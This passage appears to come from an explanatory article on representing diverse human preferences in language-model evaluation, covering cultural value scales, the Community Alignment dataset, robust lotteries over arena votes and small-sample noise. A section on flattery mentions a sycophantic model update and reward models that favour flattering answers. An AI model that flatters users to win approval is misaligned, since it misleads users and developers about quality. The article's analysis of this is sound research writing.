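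The researchers scored people's choices on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People in every country varied widely, though the most common position was near the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

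The 41% figure is less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. Each person's score on a scale came from about seven choices, so some of the variation between people must be chance. The main analysis also left out all cases where someone chose the standard Llama answer, which are the cases where a typical model's answer suited people best. The finding that models lean to one side doesn't depend on these aspects of the study, although it was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

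To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. Four common training methods all struggled to teach a model any of the four kinds of values using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. All four methods did better with the deliberately varied answers from a single model.

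They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, which provides the kind of overlap that pairwise calibration needs. 44% of the judgments include a written explanation. An arena could use the technique by sometimes showing two deliberately different answers from one model. Those votes would reveal more about taste, but they couldn't count towards a ranking of models.

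### Unnamed groups and small samples

A robust lottery protects only the groups that someone has defined. LMArena's public votes identify people only by the language of their prompts, so a Polish chemist counts as a Polish speaker but not as a chemist. If chemists in every language prefer a different model from other voters, the lottery won't protect them as a group. HUMAINE records age, ethnicity and politics, but researchers must still decide which of these to use. Pairwise calibration avoids that decision, but researchers then don't know whom each reward model represents.

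Small groups also give noisy results. The lottery analysis had 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts, fewer than the 3,000 that Frick and colleagues consider necessary for a stable ranking. The Chinese votes average about ten for each of the 253 possible pairs of models. The pair with the most disagreement between languages had 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese.

Robust methods are especially sensitive to this noise because they respond to whichever group seems worst served, and small groups produce extreme results by chance. The lottery did better on held-back votes, which it shouldn't have done if it had only fitted noise. But that doesn't make estimates of Chinese speakers' preferences between any particular pair of models reliable.

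### Flattery and errors are preferences too

An accurate representation of people's preferences includes the bad ones. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer that flatters them, a perfectly calibrated set of reward models gives 30% of its weight to models that favour that answer. A user of a customisable leaderboard could ask for answers that support their opinions, and the leaderboard would rank models accordingly. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that short-term approval can mislead a developer even when nobody asks for flattery.

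Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly because a separate model for every user could create echo chambers. They also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This would remove some extreme views, but it might also remove a reward model that represents a small group with unusual taste.

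On contested political questions, the same researchers think a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors public opinion. Arena's voters don't clearly reward neutrality. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles on political or historical disputes in which at least one answer took a side. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which chance could easily explain.

Rankings that represent different tastes still need a separate check for accuracy. Jung and colleagues also examined 2,143 battles on mathematics problems with definite answers, using two AI judges to check the results. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They often made mistakes on precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts. Splitting these voters by language or taste would produce several rankings, each still affected by votes for wrong answers.

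Robust lotteries offer a partial solution because they can include other requirements, such as a minimum average score on a benchmark. The researchers demonstrated this with a limit on cost but not with a requirement for accuracy. A popular but careless model could still be included if the other models were accurate enough to keep the average up, so a buyer who cares about errors would do better to exclude such models before running the lottery. This works only for subjects that already have test questions with reliable answers.
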